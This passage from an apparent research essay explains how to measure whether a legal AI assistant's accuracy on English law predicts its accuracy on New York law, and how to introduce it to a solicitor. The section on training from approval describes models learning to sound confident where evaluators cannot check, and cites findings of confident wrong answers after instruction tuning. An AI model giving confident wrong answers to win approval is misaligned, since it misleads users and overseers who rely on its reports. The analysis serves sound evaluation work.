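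The questions used to test what a solicitor can judge should come from her own files as well as from the assistant's logs. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), professional writers reported using AI most for work such as tasks outside their expertise, and least for tasks in which they considered themselves expert. If lawyers are similar, the logs will contain few questions on which the solicitor could catch a mistake. Specialists should score her reasons for each judgment, because she could get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing.

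Suppose she answers 50 English questions. She is confident on 40 of them and right on 34 of those:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 34 | 6 |
| Not confident | 5 | 5 |

She can check the AI's answers only on the 34 questions where she is both confident and right, because on those she can tell right answers from wrong ones.

If an AI answers all 40 questions correctly, she will think it made errors on the six where she is confident and wrong, so she will put its accuracy at 85%. If it gives the same wrong answers as she does on those six and gets the rest right, she will think it is perfect. Lu and Yin measured this agreement effect, and the designer can now use the test to see how large it could be for this user.

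The ten questions on which she is not confident are of little use for checking the AI. She gets five of them right, but if the AI contradicts her on one of those, she has no strong reason to stand by her answer. In all, 16 of the 50 questions are unfamiliar tasks for her, even though she has practised in the field for years.

The New York questions need the same treatment, mainly to find any that she confidently gets wrong. She will not think to send those to the specialist, and she may overrule the assistant when it answers them correctly.

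Forty questions give only a rough estimate. With 34 right out of 40, her true accuracy when confident could plausibly be from 71% to 93%. Pooling results from several solicitors would narrow the range for the average user, but an average can hide differences as large as those among the Stall Catchers volunteers. If the designer can test only a few people, reporting the spread is better than reporting a single figure.

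### From tested questions to new ones

The solicitor won't see those 50 questions again, so the designer has to use them to draw conclusions about kinds of question. If she was right on nine of ten questions about termination but five of ten about penalty clauses, the designer can treat termination as familiar and penalty clauses as unfamiliar, at least until there is more evidence.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, developed a more elaborate version, which estimates how likely a person is to be right on each new case. Their participants predicted from facts such as a person's job whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The method works in four steps:

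1. The participant makes predictions for a small number of sample cases.
2. A program infers a set of rules that would produce those predictions.
3. The participant corrects any rules that don't match how she thinks.
4. For a new case, the program finds similar past cases with known answers, applies her rules to them, and works out how often she would have been right, giving closer cases more weight.

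The program can then compare the solicitor's chance of being right with the AI's. Ma, Lei and colleagues developed this approach because many systems warn users not to rely on the AI whenever its confidence is low, without considering how well the user would do alone. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the solicitor has a 50% chance, a warning that makes her fall back on her own view lowers her chance of being right by ten percentage points.

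After two small preliminary studies, they tested three ways of using the estimates in an experiment with 293 people. One was to show participants both likelihoods directly. All three led to more appropriate trust than the comparison conditions, especially when the AI was wrong, and improved team performance. Participants' answers to most questions about their experience did not differ significantly between conditions, so a satisfaction survey would probably have missed the benefit.

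The method suits income records better than contracts. It needs many past cases with known answers and a sensible way to measure how similar two cases are. Income records are easier to compare because each is a short list of facts, whereas one unusual definition can change the effect of an entire contract. For legal work, grouping questions by topic is cruder but easier to defend. With either method, the designer estimates the user's chance of being right from her results on similar work, not from her own account of her ability.

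### When the AI is better than the user on her own ground

So far the solicitor has been the examiner. As models improve, the assistant may become more accurate than she is on English law, and then her corrections become less informative. Let *h* be her accuracy when she is confident and *a* the AI's accuracy on the same questions. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the two make their errors independently, the share of the AI's apparent errors that are real is

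*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

For the 40 questions on which she is confident, with *h* at 85%, this gives:

| AI's real accuracy | Accuracy she sees | Apparent errors | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| 85% | 75% | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| 95% | 82% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 85% | 6.0 | 0 |

If a user is right 85% of the time and the AI is equally accurate, half of the errors she thinks she finds in its answers are her own. When the AI is 95% accurate, more than three-quarters are, so a designer who treats her corrections as a record of the AI's faults would be collecting mostly her mistakes. She also has trouble seeing improvement. An AI whose errors are independent of hers can't seem more than 85% accurate to her, and an improvement from 85% to perfect looks like a rise of about ten points.

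The low and middle groups of Stall Catchers volunteers are the closest evidence for this situation, since the AI was more accurate than they were. Six volunteers, all in the middle group, said they had ignored its recommendations, and four of them became less accurate. Ten others said they used the AI to verify their decisions or watched the video again when it disagreed with them. Similarly, when the solicitor and the assistant disagree on a point of English law, she should look it up before correcting the assistant.

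The 34 questions she answers confidently and correctly are still a valid check, because any disagreement on them is a real error by the AI. But a good AI makes few errors, so 34 questions may not reveal any. Even if it gets all 34 right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 8%. She therefore can't use these questions to tell an assistant that is 93% accurate from one that is 99% accurate, although the first makes seven times as many mistakes.

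The specialists who score the test may also be wrong. Where the AI and the specialist disagree, the designer should show both answers to a second specialist without revealing which is which. Otherwise, when the first specialist is wrong, the test will mark the AI down for a correct answer, as the solicitor does.

### Checking an answer without being able to produce it

The four-group test measures whether the solicitor can produce a right answer herself. This is stricter than necessary, because people can sometimes recognise good work they couldn't have done. For example, a programmer can check code by running it, even if she couldn't have written it, and a solicitor can read a clause she wouldn't have found.

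The best evidence comes from a field experiment reported in *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025). It compared people doing their own occupation's work to outsiders attempting it, with and without generative AI. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), the participants were 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial technology firm. Some regularly wrote articles for the firm's website, some were marketing specialists who had never written one, and the rest were software developers and data scientists. Each person outlined an article and then wrote it, and executives scored the outline and the article from 1 to 5.

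The AI almost removed the differences between the three groups' outline scores. Without it, writers scored 3.82, marketers 3.04 and technologists 3.02, and with it all three scored between 4.05 and 4.18. On the articles, writers scored 3.96 and marketers 3.92 with AI, but technologists scored only 3.38, about the same as the 3.42 they scored without it.

Olga Pirog, IG's former head of data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the marketers already knew what good content looked like and lacked only experience writing it. The technologists lacked that knowledge. Bojinov, one of the researchers, writes with Candelon in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (2026) that technologists often cut material that made the articles work, such as calls to action, because they took it for padding. One data scientist said he had "added random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing. Harvard Business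 Review reports that many technologists pasted in the AI's suggestions. Neither account gives a score for the AI's unedited text, so it is not clear how much damage the edits did.

On New York law, the solicitor is closer to the marketers than to the data scientists. She can probably tell whether a draft covers what a commercial contract should. It is harder for her to judge whether a New York court would enforce a given clause. Her knowledge of a related legal system can mislead her there, in a way that a marketer's related knowledge rarely would, because two legal systems can attach opposite consequences to the same words. It makes sense to classify the parts of a task separately and let her check structure even where she can't check law.

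A check can catch only some kinds of error. If the assistant cites a clause or a statute, the user can open it and see whether it exists and contains the quoted words. She will catch an invented citation, but she won't notice if the assistant left out a later case that changed the meaning of a real one. Running code has the same limit. In the experiment by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, the staff-turnover model ran properly although its score was circular.

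The designer can test this ability directly. After the unaided questions, the solicitor gets a set of the assistant's New York answers, half of them wrong, with the cited sources open, and marks each one right or wrong. The designer then subtracts the share of wrong answers she accepts from the share of right answers she accepts. On the same measure, the low group of Stall Catchers volunteers scored 13 percentage points and the high group scored 71. If the solicitor accepts nine of ten right answers and eight of ten wrong ones, the sources have not made those tasks familiar, even if she reads them carefully. The wrong answers in the set should be mistakes the assistant has actually made, because planted errors are usually easier to spot.

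## Testing whether accuracy on familiar tasks predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones

The solicitor can learn how accurate the assistant is on English law by checking its answers to questions in that field. Whether she can infer its accuracy on New York law from this depends on the assistant, and she can't settle that by reading its answers more carefully. So the designer has to measure the gap in accuracy between the two, which requires someone who knows New York law.

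The gap depends on the user as well as the assistant. Suppose the firm also employs a New York attorney who has never studied English law, and the assistant correctly answers 95% of questions about English law and 60% of those about New York law. The gap is 35 points for the solicitor and minus 35 for the attorney. A vendor can't publish one gap for all its customers, but it can publish the assistant's accuracy in each system of law so that customers can calculate their own.

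### Marking the answers

The test needs a set of questions from each system of law and a specialist to mark each set:

1. Draw the questions at random from real work. On the English side, keep to the kinds of question that the solicitor has shown she can judge.
2. Have each specialist write down what a right answer must contain before seeing the assistant's answer.
3. Put the questions to the assistant as users would, with the same documents and settings, several times and in more than one wording.
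4. Have the specialists mark each answer right, wrong or declined, without telling them which model wrote it.
5. Work out the assistant's accuracy on each set and subtract.

The solicitor could mark most of the English answers herself, but her own mistakes would then count against the assistant, so an English specialist marks them. The New York specialist costs more, but the designer pays for the marking only once per version of the model, and the result applies to every user with the same mix of work. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) takes a similar approach to choosing models. Its eight-step method produces a profile of how a model performs in one application, under stated conditions, instead of a general ranking.

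The two sets can differ in difficulty as well as in law. If the English sample is mostly routine termination clauses and the New York sample is mostly hard questions about enforceability, part of the gap in accuracy comes from the difficulty of the questions. That doesn't matter for predicting how many errors the solicitor will meet, because those are the questions she will ask. But to find out whether the assistant is worse at New York law itself, the designer needs two sets with the same kinds of question in the same proportions.

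Researchers sometimes match tasks by how well people do on them. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had ten people in a pilot study judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine, then split the reviews into two sets on which people did equally well. Their AI happened to be equally accurate on both sets. A designer can't assume that a language model will be equally accurate on sets matched this way, because questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for the model.

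One run of the test, with one wording of each question, is not enough. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task and found that several looked excellent on one run and failed outright on another. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that models with nearly the same accuracy on one wording of each question can differ in how reliably they answer other wordings. However, asking 60 questions three times leaves nearly as much uncertainty as asking them once, and more than asking 180 different questions, because the assistant will tend to repeat its mistakes.

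The specialists mark declined answers separately because the solicitor can see when the assistant declines. An assistant that gets 36 of 60 New York questions right has an accuracy of 60% whether it declines the other 24 or answers them wrongly. If it declines them, she sends them to the specialist and comes to no harm, but if it answers them wrongly, she acts on the wrong answers.

Some questions have no settled answer that a specialist could use to grade the assistant. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested models on real cases in which judges had disagreed, and counted the winning side as the right answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with the court slightly more than half the time, and even a very good lawyer might not do much better. The designer should exclude such questions from the accuracy figure and grade the assistant only on whether it tells the user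 that the law is unsettled.

### A worked example

Suppose the assistant answers 60 questions on each system of law and declines none. The table gives its English result and two possible New York results. The interval is the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with each result.

| Test | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval | Expected errors in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English law | 57 of 60 | 95% | 86–98% | 5 |
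| New York law, better case | 54 of 60 | 90% | 80–95% | 10 |
| New York law, worse case | 36 of 60 | 60% | 47–71% | 40 |

If the solicitor assumes that the English figure holds for New York, she expects five wrong answers to her 100 monthly questions. She gets about ten in the better case and about 40 in the worse case.

One way to decide whether a gap is too large is to ask whether it would change what the solicitor ought to do. Suppose a specialist's opinion costs *c*, acting on a wrong answer costs *L* on average, and the specialist is always right. Acting on the assistant's answers is then cheaper than paying for opinions if the assistant's accuracy is above

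1 − *c*/*L*

If a specialist's opinion costs £500 and a mistake costs £3,000, the break-even accuracy is 83%. A solicitor who assumes the New York answers are 95% accurate will act on them, which is the right choice if their real accuracy is 90%. If it is 60%, each answer she acts on costs her an expected £1,200 in mistakes to save a £500 fee. If a mistake costs £7,000, the break-even accuracy is 93%, so she should consult the specialist even if the answers are 90% accurate, but her assumption of 95% leads her to act on them.

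Sixty questions aren't always enough to show whether an assistant's accuracy is above or below break-even. The interval for the better case, 80% to 95%, includes both break-even points. With 108 right out of 120, the same accuracy on twice as many questions, the lower end would rise to 83%. That would be just about enough to show that accuracy is above the break-even point for £3,000 mistakes, but not for £7,000 ones.

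The gap is less certain than either accuracy figure because it combines the uncertainty in both. By a standard method, the five-point gap in the better case could be anywhere from minus 5 to 16 points, and the 35-point gap in the worse case anywhere from 21 to 48. A test of this size can therefore detect a large gap but not rule out a modest one. To measure a gap of about five points to within five points either way, the designer would need around 210 questions in each system of law.

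### Relying on the whole record, part of it or none of it

If the assistant gets 54 of the 60 New York questions right and mistakes cost £3,000, the designer can let the solicitor rely on her experience of the assistant on English law. That experience will make her slightly too optimistic, so the designer should also tell her how many New York questions the assistant got right.

If the assistant gets only 36 right, the next step is to see where the 24 errors fall. They might divide like this:

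| Kind of question | English law | New York law |
|---|---|---|
| What a clause means | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Whether a court would enforce it | 28 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

In this case, the assistant's accuracy on English questions about what clauses mean is a fair guide to its accuracy on New York questions about meaning, but the same comparison is very unreliable for enforceability. The designer can therefore let users judge the assistant by the English questions about meaning, tell them that this record applies only to New York questions about meaning, and direct New York enforceability questions to the specialist.

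This works only if the user can recognise the two kinds of question before she sees the answer, and if the pattern is real. If the designer had sorted the 60 New York questions into six topics of ten, and the assistant was equally likely to get every question right, the best topic would still typically come out about four correct answers ahead of the worst by luck. The designer should therefore choose the kinds of question before marking the answers, or confirm the pattern with new questions.

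Pareek and colleagues advise using representative familiar tasks. Taken literally, this would mean finding English questions on which this assistant is right only 60% of the time. The test set doesn't have enough of them, because the assistant made only three English errors. A group with 60% accuracy could contain at most seven or eight questions, chosen to include those errors. The designer would have to look elsewhere, perhaps among rarely litigated English statutes, and then check that the assistant does as badly there.

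If the 24 errors are spread evenly over every kind of New York question, the designer should tell users that the AI's accuracy on English questions does not predict its accuracy on New York ones, and should not start them on English questions to build their trust.

### When the AI is better on the unfamiliar tasks

The assistant can also be more accurate on the unfamiliar task. If it gets 36 of 60 English questions right and 57 of 60 New York ones, the solicitor expects 40 errors in 100 New York answers, based on the English results, when there would be five. She sends all 100 to the specialist and spends £50,000 a month to avoid five mistakes that would have cost £3,000 each, or £15,000 in total.

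An English lawyer could plausibly use an assistant that is more accurate on New York contract law than on English law. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports tests in which models had to state the central legal question in a US case, given its name and citation. They did best on cases from four federal circuits, one of which covers New York, and worse on cases from the middle of the country. These tests didn't compare the United States with England, and much of New York contract law comes from state courts. But *Place Matters* (2025) also found that the rate at which leading models invent legal facts is significantly associated with place. A designer therefore can't assume that an assistant will be most accurate on the subject its user knows best.

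If the model is less accurate on English law than on New York law, improving its English answers is the right thing to do. This narrows the gap and brings the solicitor's impression of the model closer to its true accuracy on New York law, whereas it would widen the gap if the English answers were already the more accurate ones. Until the English answers improve, the designer can show her the model's accuracy on New York questions, as marked by specialists. Lu and Yin's participants relied more on a model after seeing a high accuracy figure, so this may partly offset the effect of the mistakes she sees in the English answers, although nobody has tested it against a string of visible mistakes.

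A solicitor can also misjudge an assistant that is good at both English and New York law. If she is right on 85% of the questions she feels sure about, as in the earlier example, her own mistakes can make an assistant that is 95% accurate on English law look only 82% accurate. She would then expect 18 errors in 100 New York answers, even if the assistant is right on 90% of them. She would underestimate the New York answers even though the assistant is really five points more accurate on English law. The designer should therefore calculate the gap a second time, using the English accuracy that she sees.

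### Unevenness in language models

Specialists are expensive, but existing research on language models probably can't replace the test. Researchers know that these models are uneven in ways that users find hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calls the imperfections "local" and "opaque": a model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same.

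The best-known early evidence comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and jobs such as reformatting a list. They also estimated how likely people thought an average person was to fail each question. The models did worse on questions that people consider hard, so people's judgments of difficulty were of some use in predicting errors. But with few exceptions, the models made some errors even at the lowest levels of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

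Even if the assistant solves a difficult problem in English law, the solicitor can't assume that it can handle a simple one in New York law. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are.

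The usual name for this unevenness, the "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In this experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned 758 management consultants to work with GPT-4, with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting, or without AI. On 18 tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it. Other consultants did a business problem that the researchers chose because it was outside those abilities. On that problem, 84% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the lesson.

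Evaluators also rated the coherence of the consultants' work on this problem. The average rating rose from 5.86 without AI to 6.90 with AI and 7.33 with AI and the lesson, so the work became more convincing even as its accuracy fell. The consultants were specialists working in their own field, and the solicitor is worse placed than they were to check AI advice on New York law.

The experiment can't show how often people run into such problems. According to *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post by one of the researchers in the newsletter One Useful Thing, the team wanted a problem the AI would fail and had trouble finding one. The experiment also used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might solve the same problem.

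The recent study closest to the solicitor's case is *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), which tested three models in two languages on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's equivalent. The models were right on 89–93% of the GDPR questions and 29–46% of the Saudi ones, so each model had a gap of at least 43 points. When asked only which article applied, they were almost always right on the GDPR but usually gave a confident wrong article number for the Saudi law.

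Averaged over both laws, the same models scored between 60% and 71%. For a European lawyer, that average greatly understates their accuracy on her familiar questions and greatly overstates it on her Saudi ones. The study is fairly small, with 372 answers, only 55 of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger models may do better on Saudi law. The solicitor's gap may well be smaller, because English and New York law are both widely discussed and in the same language. Still, the result shows that a model can be excellent on one law and mostly wrong on another covering the same subject.

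### Why a generally better model can still have a gap

Some evidence does seem to suggest that accuracy on familiar tasks predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes earlier work by Ilić and Gignac, who compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. In an older study with fewer models, cited by *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation was 0.56. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

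A designer might conclude that an assistant with a high English score will have a high New York score too. That confuses a correlation across models with evenness within one model. Take three invented assistants:

| Assistant | English law | New York law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| B | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| C | 95% | 65% | 30 points |

The two columns are perfectly correlated, but every assistant has a 30-point gap between them. The correlation helps a firm choose C over A, but a solicitor who uses C and assumes that 95% applies to New York will still overestimate its accuracy there by 30 points.

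Studies of this kind can't detect such a gap. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, reports that one component explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. That figure is based on standardised scores, and standardising involves subtracting each benchmark's average. Doing this to the scores in the table would remove the 30-point gap before the analysis began.

To predict C's accuracy on New York law from its accuracy on English law, the solicitor would have to know assistants' average accuracy on New York law, which only someone who has marked New York answers can supply. Here that average is 55%, and C is ten points better than average on English law, so its predicted accuracy on New York law is 65%.

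The correlations probably also overstate what a buyer can expect. The samples range from small to very large models, and in Ilić and Gignac's data the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size. A firm choosing among a few leading assistants is comparing models that are much more alike, so a better English score may be a weaker predictor of a better New York score.

Measuring unevenness within one model is harder. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of strategic games, predicts how strong a model will be at each game from its results at similar games, and measures how far off the prediction is. A model is locally jagged if these errors are large. When the researchers split their data for nine models into random halves and ranked the models by jaggedness in each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. A vendor would need a lot of data to support a claim that its model is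 more even than a rival's.

The designer can still use the method by leaving out one kind of New York question at a time, predicting the assistant's accuracy on it from the kinds that seem most similar, and comparing the prediction with the specialist's marks. If the predictions are usually far off, users shouldn't judge this assistant's accuracy on one kind of question by its accuracy on similar ones.

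### Predicting success question by question

Even an accurate New York figure leaves the solicitor with a problem. If she knows that 40 of the 100 answers are wrong, she still doesn't know which 40. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, developed a way to estimate the chance of success on each question. It works like this:

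1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, most of them running from 0 to 5 or more. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning, broad areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is.
2. The model under study answers a large set of rated questions. The researchers used 16,108, from 20 benchmarks.
3. A statistical program learns which ratings go with right and wrong answers, also taking into account how easy each question is to guess.
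4. For a new question, the program uses its ratings to estimate the chance that the model will get it right.

The researchers tried this on 15 models. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 on tasks like those the program had learned from, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy as the estimate for every question would score 0.5, because right and wrong answers would get the same estimate.

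Estimates that score 0.75 are useful but still miss many errors. Suppose 40 of the solicitor's 100 New York answers are wrong and she sends the 30 with the lowest estimates to the specialist. If the estimates for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, those 30 would include about 20 of the wrong answers, compared with about 12 if she chose at random. She would still act on about 20 wrong answers among the remaining 70.

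Her results could also be worse than that. In the preprint of the same paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that the measure fell most on new benchmarks for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and are closest to today's leading assistants. It fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for those models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others.

The scales are also too broad for her purpose. Five of them cover knowledge, each for a wide field, and none distinguishes one country's law from another's. An English and a New York question about the same kind of clause would get nearly the same ratings, and therefore similar estimates, even if the assistant is right on one and wrong on the other. The researchers designed the method so that others could add scales, so a designer could add one for the system of law, but would then need marked New York answers to train the program to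 use it.

The method does explain why a label such as "mathematical reasoning" or "contract law" is a poor guide to a model's accuracy. One of the 15 models scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark, 61.8% on a second and 13.3% on a harder version of the second. All three were labelled as tests of mathematical reasoning, but their questions made different demands. Similarly, the solicitor's screen shows "contracts" as one subject, although questions about contracts place many different demands on the assistant.

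### Gaps that come from the training data

A model may be worse at some tasks because its training data contained little that resembled them. He, Bharos and Gadiraju note that accuracy on a fixed test set does not reliably show how far people should trust a system on data from a different source. The solicitor's problem is an example of this, since English contracts are her test set.

The gap between the GDPR and the Saudi law fits this explanation, because people have written much more about the GDPR. But the study did not measure the training data, and the two laws also differ in age and original language.

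A designer can test the explanation by running the same 60 questions again and giving the assistant the relevant New York statutes and cases with each one. If the score goes from 36 to 50, missing knowledge caused much of the gap, and a search tool may fix it. If the score stays at 36, the assistant has trouble applying New York law even when it is given the text.

While marking, the specialist can also note whether each wrong New York answer would have been right under English law. An assistant that lacks a New York rule may give the English one instead. The solicitor is especially likely to accept these errors because they match her own hunch. They are also the easiest errors to warn her about.

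Training a model on the relevant material may not be enough to make it accurate on that material. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on an artificial task in which five sums could be calculated from each record, but only one was needed for the answer. A simple probe could recover the needed sum from the networks 97–98% of the time and the others 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned mainly what their training required. Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems behave the same way. If they do, a model could be trained on many New York judgments and still be poor at the parts that its training never required it to use.

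### Gaps that come from training on approval

Developers also train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Usually, evaluators compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the language model more likely to give answers of that kind. Evaluators mostly prefer right answers when they can check them, but otherwise they have to judge by whether an answer looks right.

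A hypothetical example shows how this could produce a gap. Suppose evaluators approve 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on questions they can check. Being right raises approval by 85 percentage points, so training strongly rewards accuracy. On questions they can't check, suppose they approve 80% of right answers, 70% of confident wrong ones and 30% of answers that admit to not knowing. Here, approval is only 10 points higher for a right answer than for a confident wrong one, but 40 points higher for a confident wrong answer than for an admission of not knowing. Training on these judgments would improve accuracy mostly on questions evaluators can check, and on the rest it would mostly teach the model to sound confident.

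The study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gives some support to part of this. They compared the same models before and after training to follow instructions, which for some models included human feedback. After training, the models were right more often, but they declined to answer far less often and gave many more wrong answers. In a separate experiment, people often accepted wrong answers as right, including on questions they recognised as difficult.

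This doesn't show that such training causes an accuracy gap. Many of the earlier "declined" answers were text that didn't address the question, so the models may not have become less honest about what they didn't know. The researchers also didn't compare subjects the evaluators could check with subjects they couldn't. But if the mechanism works as described, it will tend to hurt the solicitor where she is weakest, because evaluators who are not New York lawyers would miss many of the same errors she does.

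Designers also can't save money on specialists by relying on user ratings. Many products ask users to rate answers with a thumbs up or down, but a thumbs up from a user who can't check the answer shows only that it looked right to her. A high approval rate on New York questions therefore doesn't show that the answers are good. If the designer trains the next version on those ratings, the assistant may become more convincing on New York law without becoming more accurate.

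## Planning the first uses and the later checks

After the accuracy test, the designer can use the questions and the answers that specialists have marked to plan the solicitor's first days with the assistant, when she will form an opinion of it from very few answers. If she started with only questions the assistant always gets right, she would form a high opinion of it and carry some of that over to New York law, whether or not its answers there were accurate.

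### Choosing the first tasks

The first familiar tasks should give the solicitor a fair idea of how the assistant will do on the unfamiliar ones. They should be questions on English law that are similar in kind and difficulty to her New York ones, with about the same share of wrong answers. In the earlier example, the assistant correctly answered 29 of 30 English questions about the meaning of clauses and 27 of 30 New York ones. To match the 10% error rate on New York law, the designer could choose 20 English questions about meaning, 18 that the assistant got right and two that it got wrong. The test found only one wrong English answer about meaning, so the designer would probably have to mark about 30 more answers to find a second.

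Drawing the 20 questions at random would be simpler, but at that level of English accuracy, about half of such draws would contain no mistakes.

The two mistakes should be typical of the assistant. If it usually goes wrong by leaving out an exception, the solicitor would learn to look for the wrong thing from an invented case. She also needs to know how the designer chose the set, or she will conclude that the assistant gets a tenth of her English questions wrong and spend time on checks she doesn't need.

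On enforceability, the assistant got 28 of 30 questions right under English law but only 9 of 30 under New York law. An ordinary set of English-law questions therefore can't prepare her for its New York answers. Making 70% of the answers in the set wrong would match its New York error rate but badly misrepresent its English work. It is better to show her a few of the marked New York answers with the specialist's corrections, and tell her to refer New York enforceability questions.

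### Teaching users when to ask someone else

Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes training of this sort, in which a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology teaches clinicians in radiology when to work with an AI's advice. David Sontag, a principal investigator at MIT Jameel Clinic, suggests that doctors who use AI for treatment decisions may one day have to do similar training first.

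A version for the solicitor could be short. She reads a New York question and the assistant's answer, chooses whether to act on it or refer it, and then sees what the specialist said. After several examples, the designer states the rule they illustrate, such as "refer questions about whether a New York court would enforce a clause". She can follow that rule without judging the answers, because she only has to recognise the kind of question.

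Users may also want to know about the AI as a whole before they start. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer, to learn what medical experts want to know when they are first introduced to a diagnostic assistant. *To Err Is AI!*, by He and colleagues, cites this research as an example of making AI more transparent through its global properties, meaning facts about the model in general rather than reasons for one prediction. For the solicitor, these might include how recent the AI's New York sources are, and whether it more often misses real problems with a clause or reports nonexistent ones.

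In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report that training materials for a medical AI assistant affected pathologists' strategies in a study deployment. The new strategies weren't necessarily better, though, and an experiment by He and colleagues shows how training can fail.

He and colleagues gave 234 people hotel reviews and asked which were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants worked through eight training examples. They judged whether the AI's advice was right, corrected the words it had highlighted as its reasons, and then saw the correct answers. The researchers had the AI get four of the eight wrong, a lower accuracy than in the main task, because they wanted to encourage a critical attitude without revealing how accurate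 it was.

The training did not improve appropriate reliance. Among the people who had it, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and the share of disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer fell from 34% to 28%. The training may not have caused this fall, because changes in reliance did not differ significantly across the groups, including one that had no training.

Participants already underestimated the AI before the second round. On average, they thought it had been right on 5.8 of ten reviews, when it had been right on eight, and their average estimate was the same afterwards. Examples with a 50% error rate were unlikely to correct that. If the designer shows the solicitor more mistakes than she would normally meet, to teach her what they look like, the designer should also show her the real error rate.

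### How much first impressions matter

Whether an AI's first answers are right or wrong can affect users who are able to judge them. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods with labels from a simulated classifier, 19 right and 21 wrong. Some participants had taken at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the others knew little or nothing about it. Half of each group saw all the right labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first.

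Among the 111 people in the analysis, the order of correct and wrong labels mattered only to those who knew the subject. Of the 28 experienced participants who saw correct labels first, 21 said their trust had fallen as the mistakes appeared. Of the 27 who saw wrong labels first, only eight said their trust had risen. Another 11 said they had never trusted the classifier, and five said their trust had fallen, even though the last 19 labels were all correct. One participant noticed the improvement but found the early mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. The novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy whichever order they saw.

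Part of this result would appear even if people gave early labels no extra weight, because Nourani and colleagues averaged eight trust ratings taken during the task. Someone who kept an exact running tally of the classifier's accuracy would have averaged about 80% across the eight ratings if the correct labels came first and about 17% if the incorrect ones did, although both tallies finish at 47.5%. The participants' final estimates of its accuracy are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Experienced people who saw the correct labels first still gave higher estimates than those who saw the incorrect ones first. On a general trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order narrowly missed statistical significance.

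The study also doesn't show that early errors are bad for users. A classifier that is wrong more than half the time deserves little trust, so it was reasonable for the experts to give up on it. But if the solicitor gave up on an assistant that is right on 90% of her New York questions, she would lose a lot of good advice.

The effects of an early failure need not be permanent. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) followed 201 people through three sessions in a week. In each session, participants searched for two homes that met a list of requirements and could ask a system for a suggestion. The system was either right or wrong for the whole session, and the order of good and bad sessions varied between groups.

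When only one of the three sessions was good, average trust was higher if the good session came first than if it came last. This comparison has the same weakness as the averages in the insect study. When two sessions were good, the order made no significant difference. People whose bad session came first trusted the system more after each of the two good sessions that followed.

Participants could check a suggested home by clicking on it and reading the details, so these were familiar tasks and they could see the advice improve. The solicitor would see the same on English law if she kept using the assistant. Someone who stops asking won't find out if the answers get better, and in the group that got only bad advice, the share asking for a suggestion fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last.

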